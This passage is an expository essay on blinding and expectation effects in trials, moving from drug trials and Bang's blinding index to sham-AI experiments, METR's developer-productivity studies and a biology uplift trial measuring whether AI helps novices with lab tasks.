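A trial that begins blind can lose its blinding if a treatment's effects or traces reveal who received it, which is called functional unblinding. For example, an antidepressant may cause a dry mouth, and patients who notice this may conclude that they are taking the drug rather than a placebo and feel more hopeful. Depression scores depend heavily on how patients say they feel, so that hope can be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

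One remedy is an active placebo, which causes similar side effects without treating the illness. A 2004 Cochrane review by Joanna Moncrieff and two colleagues found only small differences between antidepressants and active placebos. This fits the idea that side effects had inflated results in other trials, but doesn't prove it, because the trials may have differed in other ways.

Taste can also reveal a treatment. Webster and colleagues describe a trial in which vitamin C appeared to help people with colds. The vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebos sweet, and the benefit disappeared among participants who had not worked out which they were taking. This is suggestive, but the participants who remained unaware were not a random group and may have differed from the rest. Assessors can pick up clues as well. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials where, for instance, an X-ray showed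 ceramic material that only the experimental treatment used. AI-written text can give graders a similar clue.

Blinding is much harder to maintain in trials of psychedelic drugs and MDMA (ecstasy) because the drugs' immediate effects are so noticeable. Lykos Therapeutics applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of MDMA, combined with psychotherapy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Its two main trials compared MDMA with an inactive placebo, and both arms received the same therapy. Most participants could tell what they had taken. The raters who scored their symptoms did not know, but they based the scores on interviews, so participants' hope or disappointment could still affect the results.

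In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the available data did not show the MDMA treatment to be effective. The agency declined to approve it in August and asked for another trial. Functional unblinding was a central concern, and others included gaps in the safety data and allegations of misconduct. Because of the unblinding, the difference between the arms combines the drug's effect with the optimism of people who knew they had received it and the disappointment of people who knew they had not, in unknown proportions. This does not show that MDMA is ineffective.

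### Bang's blinding index

Researchers can check how well blinding held by asking people which treatment they think they received. A blinding index turns the answers into a number. The most useful one for comparing arms is Bang's, which the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give a formula that, for a single arm, amounts to this:

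BI = (C − W) / (C + W + K)

C is the number of people who guess their assignment correctly, W the number who guess wrongly, and K the number who say they don't know. The index is 1 if everyone is right, −1 if everyone is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number.

Suppose the invented trial had given its control arm a sham AI, and the researchers asked all 200 students which system they had used.

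| Arm | Guessed real chatbot | Guessed sham | Didn't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot | 70 | 10 | 20 | (70 − 10) / 100 = 0.60 |
| Sham AI | 25 | 45 | 30 | (45 − 25) / 100 = 0.20 |

In the chatbot arm, the proportion of students who identified their assignment beyond what balanced guessing would produce was 0.60 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.73). The interval for the sham arm was 0.04 to 0.36. Trialists sometimes treat blinding as successful when this value is between −0.2 and 0.2, or less strictly between −0.3 and 0.3, but these limits are only conventions. The blind failed in the chatbot arm by either standard.

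If the sham had been more convincing, so that 65 of its users thought it was real, 10 thought it was a sham and 25 didn't know, the sham arm's index would be −0.55. That is further from zero than before, but expectations could do little to create a difference between the arms, because 70% of one arm and 65% of the other would believe they had the real chatbot. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe a Chinese acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, as did 19 of the 21 who had the sham, giving indices of 1 and −0.81. The sum of the two arms' indices is small when beliefs are similar, and in this trial it was 0.19.

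Other indices can rate the same answers differently. Imagine that in each arm 15 people guess correctly, nobody guesses wrongly and 85 don't know. Bang's index is 0.15 in both arms, which passes the usual test. The older James index, on which 1 means perfect blinding, is 0.85. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative that ignores the people who don't know. That index is 1, its worst possible value. Readers need the full table of guesses as well as the index.

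Assessors can also guess which group they are assessing. In an American trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, cardiologists reviewed initial scan interpretations made by either an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist). The cardiologists' blinding indices were 0.07 and 0.09, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Assessors can therefore be blinded to AI involvement, at least when the output has a standard form.

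### Correct guesses and treatments that work

Some trialists think that researchers should not test blinding at all, because patients who get better may reasonably conclude that they had the real treatment. Suppose a drug helps 60 of 100 patients, a placebo helps 40 of 100, and patients' only clue to their treatment is whether they improve. Everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". In each arm 60 people are right and 40 are wrong, so Bang's index is 0.20 in both and reaches the stricter limit. If the drug helps 90 patients and the placebo only 10, both indices are 0.80, so a more effective drug makes the blinding look worse even when patients have no other information about which treatment they received.

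The statistician Stephen Senn argues that a successful double-blind trial should lead to "unblinding through efficacy", in which people guess the treatment from how well it works. David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, called testing for blindness a "mug's game". He cited a stroke-prevention trial of aspirin and another drug, sulfinpyrazone, in which the clinicians expected sulfinpyrazone to work better. They tended to assume that patients who did well had received it, but aspirin proved more effective. Their guesses reflected their expectations about the drugs rather than a failure of blinding.

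The objection influenced the CONSORT reporting standard, which recommended in 2001 that trials report how well blinding had worked but dropped the recommendation in later versions. Few trials had followed it. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (Kolahi, Bang and Park, 2009) cites a survey in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported testing whether blinding had worked.

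Webster and colleagues accept that a correct guess does not prove that blinding failed, but they still want trials that ask participants to guess their treatment to report the results. Beliefs that differ between the arms could affect the outcome whether or not they are correct. Sackett's example shows that guesses are hard to interpret, which is a reason to collect better information about them. Webster and colleagues suggest asking participants why they made their guess. Someone who answers "my mouth is dry" has noticed a side effect, whereas someone who answers "I feel better" may have recovered for other reasons.

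Guesses participants make about their treatment early in a trial, before it has had time to work, are more likely to reveal a leak from taste, appearance or careless staff. Guesses at the end also reflect what participants have inferred from their progress. However, asking early may make participants suspicious. Kolahi and colleagues recommend asking at both points, and testing before the trial whether outsiders can tell the treatments apart.

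Even with careful questions, researchers can't always tell whether patients' beliefs about their treatment affected the outcome. Kolahi and colleagues describe a trial of acupuncture for pain after wisdom-tooth surgery, in which real and sham acupuncture worked about equally well. Patients who believed they had received the real treatment reported less pain. Their belief may have eased the pain, or patients who happened to have less pain may have decided that their acupuncture was real.

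The same ambiguity would be harder to avoid in a trial that used a sham AI. Patients can at least report a dry mouth separately from an antidepressant's benefit, but when a chatbot gives a student a useful answer, the help itself suggests that the student has the real AI.

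## Participants who expect AI to help

Participants in an uplift trial usually know whether they have AI, and most of them expect it to help. Experiments with fake AI systems suggest that this expectation strongly affects how well people think they will do, but has little or no effect on their performance in short tasks. The expectation can matter more in longer trials with real AI, because it influences how people use the AI, which tasks they agree to attempt and how hard they try without it.

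### Clues to what the researchers want

The psychiatrist Martin Orne drew psychologists' attention to demand characteristics in a 1962 paper, *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. Many assumed it was a test of endurance.

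Orne concluded that participants want a study to succeed and look for clues to its purpose. They find these clues in rumours about the research, the instructions and the procedure. For example, if researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, any participant can work out that the researchers expect a change.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether programmers work faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI system that suggests code. The job posting for the study hinted that Copilot would help by calling it an "AI driven productivity tool". It also said that programmers would do the task with or without Copilot.

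Knowing the hypothesis does not always change the results, though. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) repeated five survey experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects hardly changed. Even paying people to answer in line with the hypothesis did not consistently change them.

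This is good evidence about online surveys, but it may not apply to uplift trials. Orne suggested that participants who become fully aware of a hypothesis may overcorrect in trying to be honest, so a hint could influence them more than an open statement. Survey questions also take little effort to answer, whereas an uplift trial may depend on hours of work. Students without the chatbot can easily do worse by giving up, even though students who have it can't solve a hard problem just by wanting it to look good.

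### Experiments with a sham AI

Researchers can test the effect of belief alone by giving people a sham AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to unscramble words online. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and emotions through a webcam. They told a second group that the difficulty would depend on their errors, and a third that they would get no such support. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

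The analysis covered 255 people. Those with the error-based system had higher expectations for their performance than the control group, and they still rated it more highly afterwards. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations. Neither story improved performance. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the error-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%.

In a second experiment, 75 people each solved 40 puzzles with the webcam system supposedly switched on and 40 without it. This time they expected to solve about three more puzzles with the system, but they scored almost the same in both conditions. They predicted their score with the sham AI very accurately but underestimated how well they would do without it.

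Kosch and colleagues still see a possible effect on performance, because people who expected more from the AI also tended to gain more with it (a correlation of 0.28). This is weak evidence, since the researchers did not control how much each person expected. Participants also made their second prediction after finishing the first set of puzzles, so someone who was improving with practice could predict a higher score for the second set with or without the AI.

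Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found that participants performed slightly better when told an AI was helping them. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it was. Participants wore electrodes, and the researchers told them that in half of the 400 rounds an AI would use their stress level to adjust the pace. In the rounds with the sham AI, participants responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%.

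Kloft and colleagues told about half the participants that the system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Participants expected to do better with the AI whichever description they had read, and the description made no clear difference to their average speed or accuracy. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and on average they still expected the AI to make them faster.

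It isn't clear that expectation caused the 7-millisecond gain. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session. The gain did not depend on whether people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, although only ten rejected the story completely. A notice on the screen showed throughout whether the AI was active, which might have made people more alert even if they expected no help. Finally, the researchers had set out to test for differences between the positive and negative descriptions, not for an overall gain.

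Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They told the students in one condition that machine learning was correcting their movements, and in another that an AI was using signals from a sensor on the hand. Students expected to do much better in both, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly between conditions.

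| Experiment | Measure | Expected with sham AI | Expected without | Actual with sham AI | Actual without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Puzzles solved out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues | Correct letters out of 200 | 142 | 130 | 180 | 179 |
| von Felten and colleagues | Expectation from 1 to 7; actual throughput in bits per second | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.57 and 5.60 | 5.54 |

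The actual puzzle and letter scores were converted from percentages. The expected letter scores combine estimates from before and after the task. Throughput is a standard measure of pointing performance that combines speed and accuracy.

The mouse experiment is consistent with the letter experiment. Von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. The students' throughput was about 1% higher with the imaginary sensor than without it, and reaction time in the letter task also improved by about 1%. An effect that small could exist in both experiments, and 28 people would be too few to detect it.

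A short description of an AI can change what people predict, but it changes their performance only if they do something differently, and these tasks gave them few ways to do that. Nobody can try much harder to see a letter that appears for a twentieth of a second, whereas someone with four hours to plan an experiment can recheck the work or stop early. The sham experiments therefore don't put an upper limit on expectancy effects in long trials. They also can't show what happens when people trust a real AI too much, because a sham gives no advice to follow. They do show that participants' own ratings are poor evidence of uplift. In interviews, many of the students said that the supposedly AI-assisted mouse felt smoother or faster, and none suspected that the AI did not exist.

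### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the best-known measurement of the gap between how much people believe real AI helps them and how much it does. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

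For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI. After the study, they believed it had taken 80. The measured effect corresponded to 119 minutes, with a 95% interval of 102 to 139. Economists and machine learning experts who forecast the result were less accurate than the developers, at 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

Nobody was blind in this trial, and the developers timed themselves. But they expected AI to save time, so a wish to confirm that expectation should have made AI look faster. Becker and colleagues also compared the reported times with the length of the developers' screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported times. The developers had apparently timed individual tasks honestly but still formed the wrong impression of AI's overall effect. They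 could do so because each developer did a task only once, with or without AI, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

Expectation may still have contributed to the slowdown by changing what the developers did. They were free to ignore the AI even on tasks that allowed it, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led developers to keep using it. Several developers also said that being in an experiment sometimes made them use AI more than was productive. It is unclear whether this overuse made the slowdown worse. In the paper's text, the slowdown is similar for developers who used AI normally and those who overused it, but in the caption of the relevant chart, it is greater for those who experimented or used AI as much as possible. With 16 developers, the difference could easily be due to chance.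 Any slowdown from overuse would be part of E in the invented trial's sum, so it counts as bias only if the question is what the tool itself can contribute.

The appendix examines other features of the experiment that might have produced the result. Developers rarely broke the rules; the researchers saw AI use in only 3 of the 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it. Developers left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, 7 without AI and 6 with it, but those who finished everything still showed a 21% slowdown with AI. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they may have saved their best hours for working without it. They also wrote 47% more code, relative to the forecast size of the task, when they could use AI. Chance could explain that difference, but they may have used the AI to do more than the task required,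 which would account for some of the extra time.

The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. At the favourable end of the interval, AI would have lengthened tasks by only 2%, which is practically no effect. Even then, the developers' belief in a 20% saving would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

### Developers who would not work without AI

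METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. The second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
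|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

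Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving on the remaining seven is 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before the researchers assign any to a condition.

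Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. This probably makes working without AI look better than it is, just as a control group looks better when its weak students drop out. Abandoning tasks after assignment therefore biases the comparison even for the tasks that remain, whereas withholding tasks before assignment does not.

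METR thinks these problems hid some of AI's benefit, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saved. This is likely, but it assumes developers could tell where AI would help. In the first trial, they were good at predicting which tasks would take longest but wrong about whether AI would speed up their work. If developers in the second study often misjudged which tasks suited AI, withholding the tasks they thought suited it would have distorted the result less than METR fears. However, the newer tools were much more capable, and a developer who expects AI to save 18 hours is unlikely to be wrong that it would save time.

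The self-reported times also became less reliable in the second trial. Developers with the latest tools often started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. So although self-reports agreed with screen recordings in the first trial, they may not have in the second.

### Believed and measured savings

People can underestimate how much AI helps them. In the Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A computer timed them, and 35 people in each arm finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). Participants estimated a gain of only 35%.

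Participants' error may have been even larger than those figures suggest. The researchers describe the 35% as an increase in productivity, which corresponds to a time saving of 26%, while a time saving of 55.8% corresponds to a productivity increase of 126%. Participants may not have been distinguishing between productivity and time saved, so it is hard to say how large their error was.

Programmers in the control arm did not use Copilot in the trial, but after watching a one-minute video demonstration, they also estimated an average gain of 35%. Those who had just worked with Copilot were apparently no better informed than those who had only seen the video, and may have based their estimates mostly on a general opinion of the tool.

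Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the different results of the Copilot and METR trials to their tasks. The Copilot trial used a short, self-contained exercise, while the METR trial used changes to large projects that the developers already knew well. This may explain why AI sped up the work in the first trial and slowed it in the second, but participants in both thought that it had helped, by 35% and 20% respectively. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 doctors who used AI to draft their notes. Of these, 86.5% thought that they were spending less time on documentation, but those who thought so were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

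Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested whether experience corrects such mistakes. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people, using simple tasks such as arithmetic and editing a sentence. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and other people did them with or without a chatbot. The predictions implied that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI. The first group predicted the time without AI quite accurately, but the tasks took about twice as long with AI as they had expected. More than half of the time with AI was spent writing the prompt.

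In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for the next two. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more inclined to think that it was faster, so a few minutes of experience had made their judgement worse. Because typing a request could take longer than doing these short tasks, the size of the error probably doesn't carry over to longer ones.

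The same pattern appears in research on programmers more generally. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, against 55% of results based on objective measures. The comparison is rough, because the studies measured different things and some contributed several results. Questionnaire wording may explain part of the gap, because a developer who disagrees that AI improved their productivity could mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

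What people have read about AI can also affect their estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had corrected their estimates towards the truth. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because the staff who answered it knew what METR had found.

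METR has some reason to think the highest answers were exaggerated. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The survey is better evidence of what keen users believe than of how much AI helps them.

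### Disappointment and extra effort without AI

Participants without AI can change a trial's result as easily as those with it, and in either direction. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 minutes with it, a true saving of 20%. If control participants are disappointed at not having AI and take 110 minutes, the measured saving rises to 27%. If they want to prove that they can manage without AI and take 90 minutes, the measured saving falls to 11%.

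Recruitment and procedure can make disappointment more likely. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave some engineers at a large software company access to Copilot for three weeks and told others to use no AI coding tools. A daily questionnaire for both groups asked the control arm how they might have used AI that day. The question may have been informative, but it also reminded them of what they were missing. Butler and colleagues were mainly interested in how beliefs about AI change, so the reminders could have affected what they were measuring.

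Paying participants for speed can counteract the discouragement of having to work without AI. Peng and colleagues paid programmers $160 for finishing within 30 minutes and progressively less for slower work, so both arms had a reason to hurry. But the payment stopped falling at 150 minutes, when it reached $20. The average control participant took longer than that, and so had no financial reason to hurry after that point. The four slowest participants, who each took more than 300 minutes, were all in the control arm. Peng and colleagues say that their result holds without those four, so a few discouraged programmers did not produce it. Discouragement across the whole control arm could still have increased the measured time saving, but we can't estimate by how much from this trial.

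In METR's design, every developer works both with and without AI, so no control group is disappointed for the whole study. Developers who dislike working without AI may still do those tasks grudgingly, and the second study showed that some would not do them at all.

In a trial about dangerous abilities, a harmless model can look dangerous if participants in the control arm get discouraged and try less hard. If they try harder instead because they see the AI group as rivals, a dangerous model can look safe. Researchers can partly check for these differences in effort by comparing time spent on the task, but AI can shorten the work for people who are trying equally hard. They could also ask participants how motivated they were, although people who have just failed may not answer reliably.

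## Uplift trials in the laboratory, where instruments measure success

Researchers can remove most grading bias by using instruments to measure success. The research nonprofit Active Site did this in a summer 2025 trial of whether AI helps novices learn laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers found no significant uplift on their main measure. They blinded nearly everyone except the participants, so the remaining doubts are mostly about how participants behaved and how few of them succeeded.

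*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials: a pipetting warm-up, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a measurement of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

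### From random assignment to analysis

All 153 people had enrolled before the first assignment, which ensured allocation concealment. An independent statistician ran the assignment program, using starting numbers from a public random-number source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers had registered in advance the times from which they would take these numbers, so nobody could rerun the program until it produced a convenient split. The statistician then loaded the list directly into the study's database, which hid it from the staff.

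Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret four-letter code for labelling samples. A staff member who had worked out that Wise Wolf was using AI still could not tell which samples were Wise Wolf's.

Two coordinators collected the samples. They knew who was in which arm, but they had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data. The assessors received samples from both arms mixed together in batches, so they could not tell from a sample's arrival time which room it came from.

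Instruments then took the measurements, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. Some human judgement remained in the DNA and RNA tasks, where participants submitted their own results and staff checked them against the data. But an assessor's expectations could do little to influence the assessment, and a tube of cells, unlike an essay, has no writing style that might reveal a chatbot's help.

The researchers wrote the analysis plan and the code before they learned who was in which arm. They registered the trial before it began and the full plan while it was under way.

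These steps should bring the grading bias (G) in the invented trial's sum close to zero, along with the analyst's bias (A) in the planned analyses. They also reduce the staff's influence (S), as does the rule that staff gave no technical instruction. All participants received the same four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to an arm, so an enthusiastic instructor could not favour one arm. The drawback is that the control participants were then denied the tool they had just been trained to use.

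It is less clear that all the staff stayed blind. Hong and colleagues list the two coordinators as the only exceptions, but the arms worked in separate rooms. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, adds that trained safety officers oversaw participants continuously. Anyone working in one of those rooms could presumably see whether the screens showed chatbots. A safety officer's opinion of AI could not change an instrument's reading, but it could affect how warmly the officer treated participants.

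### Planned results and later ones

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Planned, primary |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Planned, secondary |
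| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | Planned, secondary |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Planned, supporting |
| A "typical" task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

The primary result depends on the nine people who completed the full sequence, four with AI and five without. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates practically equal. The interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so the trial can't rule out a substantial uplift on the full sequence. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size.

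Experimenter expectancy is an unlikely explanation for this null result. The researchers had planned for a large uplift, and the forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed beforehand (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) also expected one. If those expectations had influenced the trial, they should have raised the measured uplift.

The strongest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just over the usual 5% threshold. In a planned exploratory analysis, AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

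The preregistration named a z-test, which is unreliable when successes are rare, and the later analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test. In its simplest form, the z-test gives a P value of about 0.042 for the cell culture numbers, which would have counted as significant. The researchers switched tests while blinded, so they can't have been aiming for either result, and the switch was clearly right for the primary outcome. Still, the cell culture result is borderline, because its significance depends on which of two standard tests is used.

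The trial also had four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be up to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Hong and colleagues argue that each task is a separate skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That choice is defensible, but it is a reason not to rely on the best of the four results.

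The cell culture result is significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), but this is nearly the same evidence as the result for all participants. The AI arm had 11 more successes than the control arm in both analyses, 53 against 42 among all participants and 51 against 40 among the regular attenders. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders mostly removes people who failed, about equally from each arm, which makes the same gap look larger.

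After these results, Hong and colleagues fitted statistical models that combined all five tasks. Their preferred model estimates that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the primary outcome's only by coincidence. Pooling is a sensible way to get more from sparse data, but the researchers chose this model post hoc, as they clearly state, and five tasks are a small basis for a claim about typical ones.

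The distinction is less clear in Active Site's public summary. Directly after the primary result, it gives a best estimate of 0.69 to 2.4 times, which comes from the post-hoc model of the core tasks. The planned analysis gave a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62, so a reader of the summary would think the trial was more precise than it was.

Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, more AI users than control participants had reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are nested. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the fourth, so a lead early in a task tends to persist through the later steps. The first step in each task is the participant's own report of having started, which depends on confidence as well as skill. In virus production, one step used a cut-off of 5% on a measure for which the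 planned milestone required 25%. More AI users than control participants reached the 5% cut-off, but ten people in each arm reached the planned milestone.

### Participants who knew their arm

The biggest remaining risk of bias is that participants knew whether they had AI, so those without it could have become discouraged or worked harder to compete.

The data show little sign of either. In each arm, 64 participants attended regularly enough to count as having completed the trial. Average self-rated effort on a standard workload questionnaire was 5.7 in both arms in the first week. By the eighth week it was 5.4 without AI and 5.1 with it, a small gap given that individual scores typically varied by about 2 points. If the gap is real, the control arm was trying slightly harder by the end, which would hide some uplift.

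These effort scores leave out people who never started a task, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and answered the questionnaire only for those they said they were working on. Someone who decided the DNA task was hopeless without AI and never began would have no effort score for it. More AI users than controls started tasks, but the trial can't show whether they did so because AI told them how, which would be uplift, or because having AI made them feel capable, which would be an expectancy effect (and one that a real novice with a chatbot would have too).

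Between week 2 and week 8, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while AI users became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues attribute the change among AI users to the models' limitations, because frustration and effort were similar in the two arms. That is plausible, especially as both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The control arm's growing confidence in AI is harder to explain, since they had no new experience of it in the lab. People who keep failing at a task may come to overrate the one tool they weren't allowed to use.

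Any boost from optimism in the AI arm should have faded over the eight weeks, which would shrink the measured uplift. Meanwhile, the control arm had more and more reason to feel deprived, and growing resentment would enlarge the uplift. Both effects may have been small, since belief in a sham AI hardly changed performance in short experiments, but participants had far more time to give up in this trial. They also took the first survey after learning which arm they were in, so it can't show how the assignment changed their expectations.

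Four control participants admitted to using AI against the rules, two of them only once, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change any conclusion. The true number could be higher, because people tend to under-report breaking rules and participants went home every day to their own phones and computers. Any such use would make the measured uplift too small.

Even if participants' beliefs had no effect, the result would depend on how well they used the models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes for METR that a trial of this type measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. For example, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. He thinks trials may therefore underestimate what AI can do for people in the real world, but says nobody yet knows whether they do.

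### Separate rooms, one-sided tests and a changed threshold

Putting the arms in separate rooms kept control participants from reading a chatbot's advice over someone's shoulder. But each room had its own equipment, supervisors and mood, and any effect of those differences would look the same as an effect of AI. Such differences could bias the result in either direction.

It also makes the result less certain than the published intervals suggest. Each arm had morning and afternoon sessions, so the 153 participants formed four groups of about 38, each sharing a room. If 2% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between the groups, the variance of each arm's average would rise by a factor of 1 + 37 × 0.02 = 1.74, and the intervals should be about a third wider. The 2% is only an illustration, and two groups per arm are too few to estimate the real figure well.

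The one-sided tests make it easier to find uplift. They test only for a benefit from AI, so when a result favours AI, its P value is half what a conventional two-sided test would give. A two-sided test would raise the P value for cell culture among regular attenders from 0.025 to about 0.05, right at the threshold for significance. The researchers chose one-sided tests in the preregistration, which is defensible in a safety study because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The choice doesn't change the estimates, and it can't explain the null primary result, since it made uplift easier to find. But the primary P value of 0.759 isn't useful for judging whether AI made people perform worse.

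After the trial, but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They explain that participants had received too little material to reach the original amount, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. Because they were blind, they could not deliberately choose a threshold that favoured one arm. The new threshold could still have favoured one arm by accident, if that arm had more near misses, and they do not report the result under the old threshold.

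It is possible to work out how much this could matter for the primary outcome. Anyone who met the original threshold also met the easier one, so under the original rule the successes would have come from the same nine people. The outcome most favourable to AI would be that all four AI users still passed and all five control participants failed. If AI made no difference, the probability that four successes would all fall in the AI arm is:

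(77 × 76 × 75 × 74) / (153 × 152 × 151 × 150) ≈ 0.062

Even in this extreme case, the result would not have been significant on Fisher's test, so the change did not turn a significant uplift into a null result. It could still have altered the estimate substantially.

An earlier amendment probably helped the control arm slightly. On the second day, when few participants were passing the pipetting warm-up, the researchers made it easier to move on to the next tasks. Control participants took longer on the warm-up, a median of three days compared with two in the treatment arm, so they had more to gain from the change. This would have reduced the measured uplift, though presumably only a little, because weeks of the trial remained.

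### What the transcripts added

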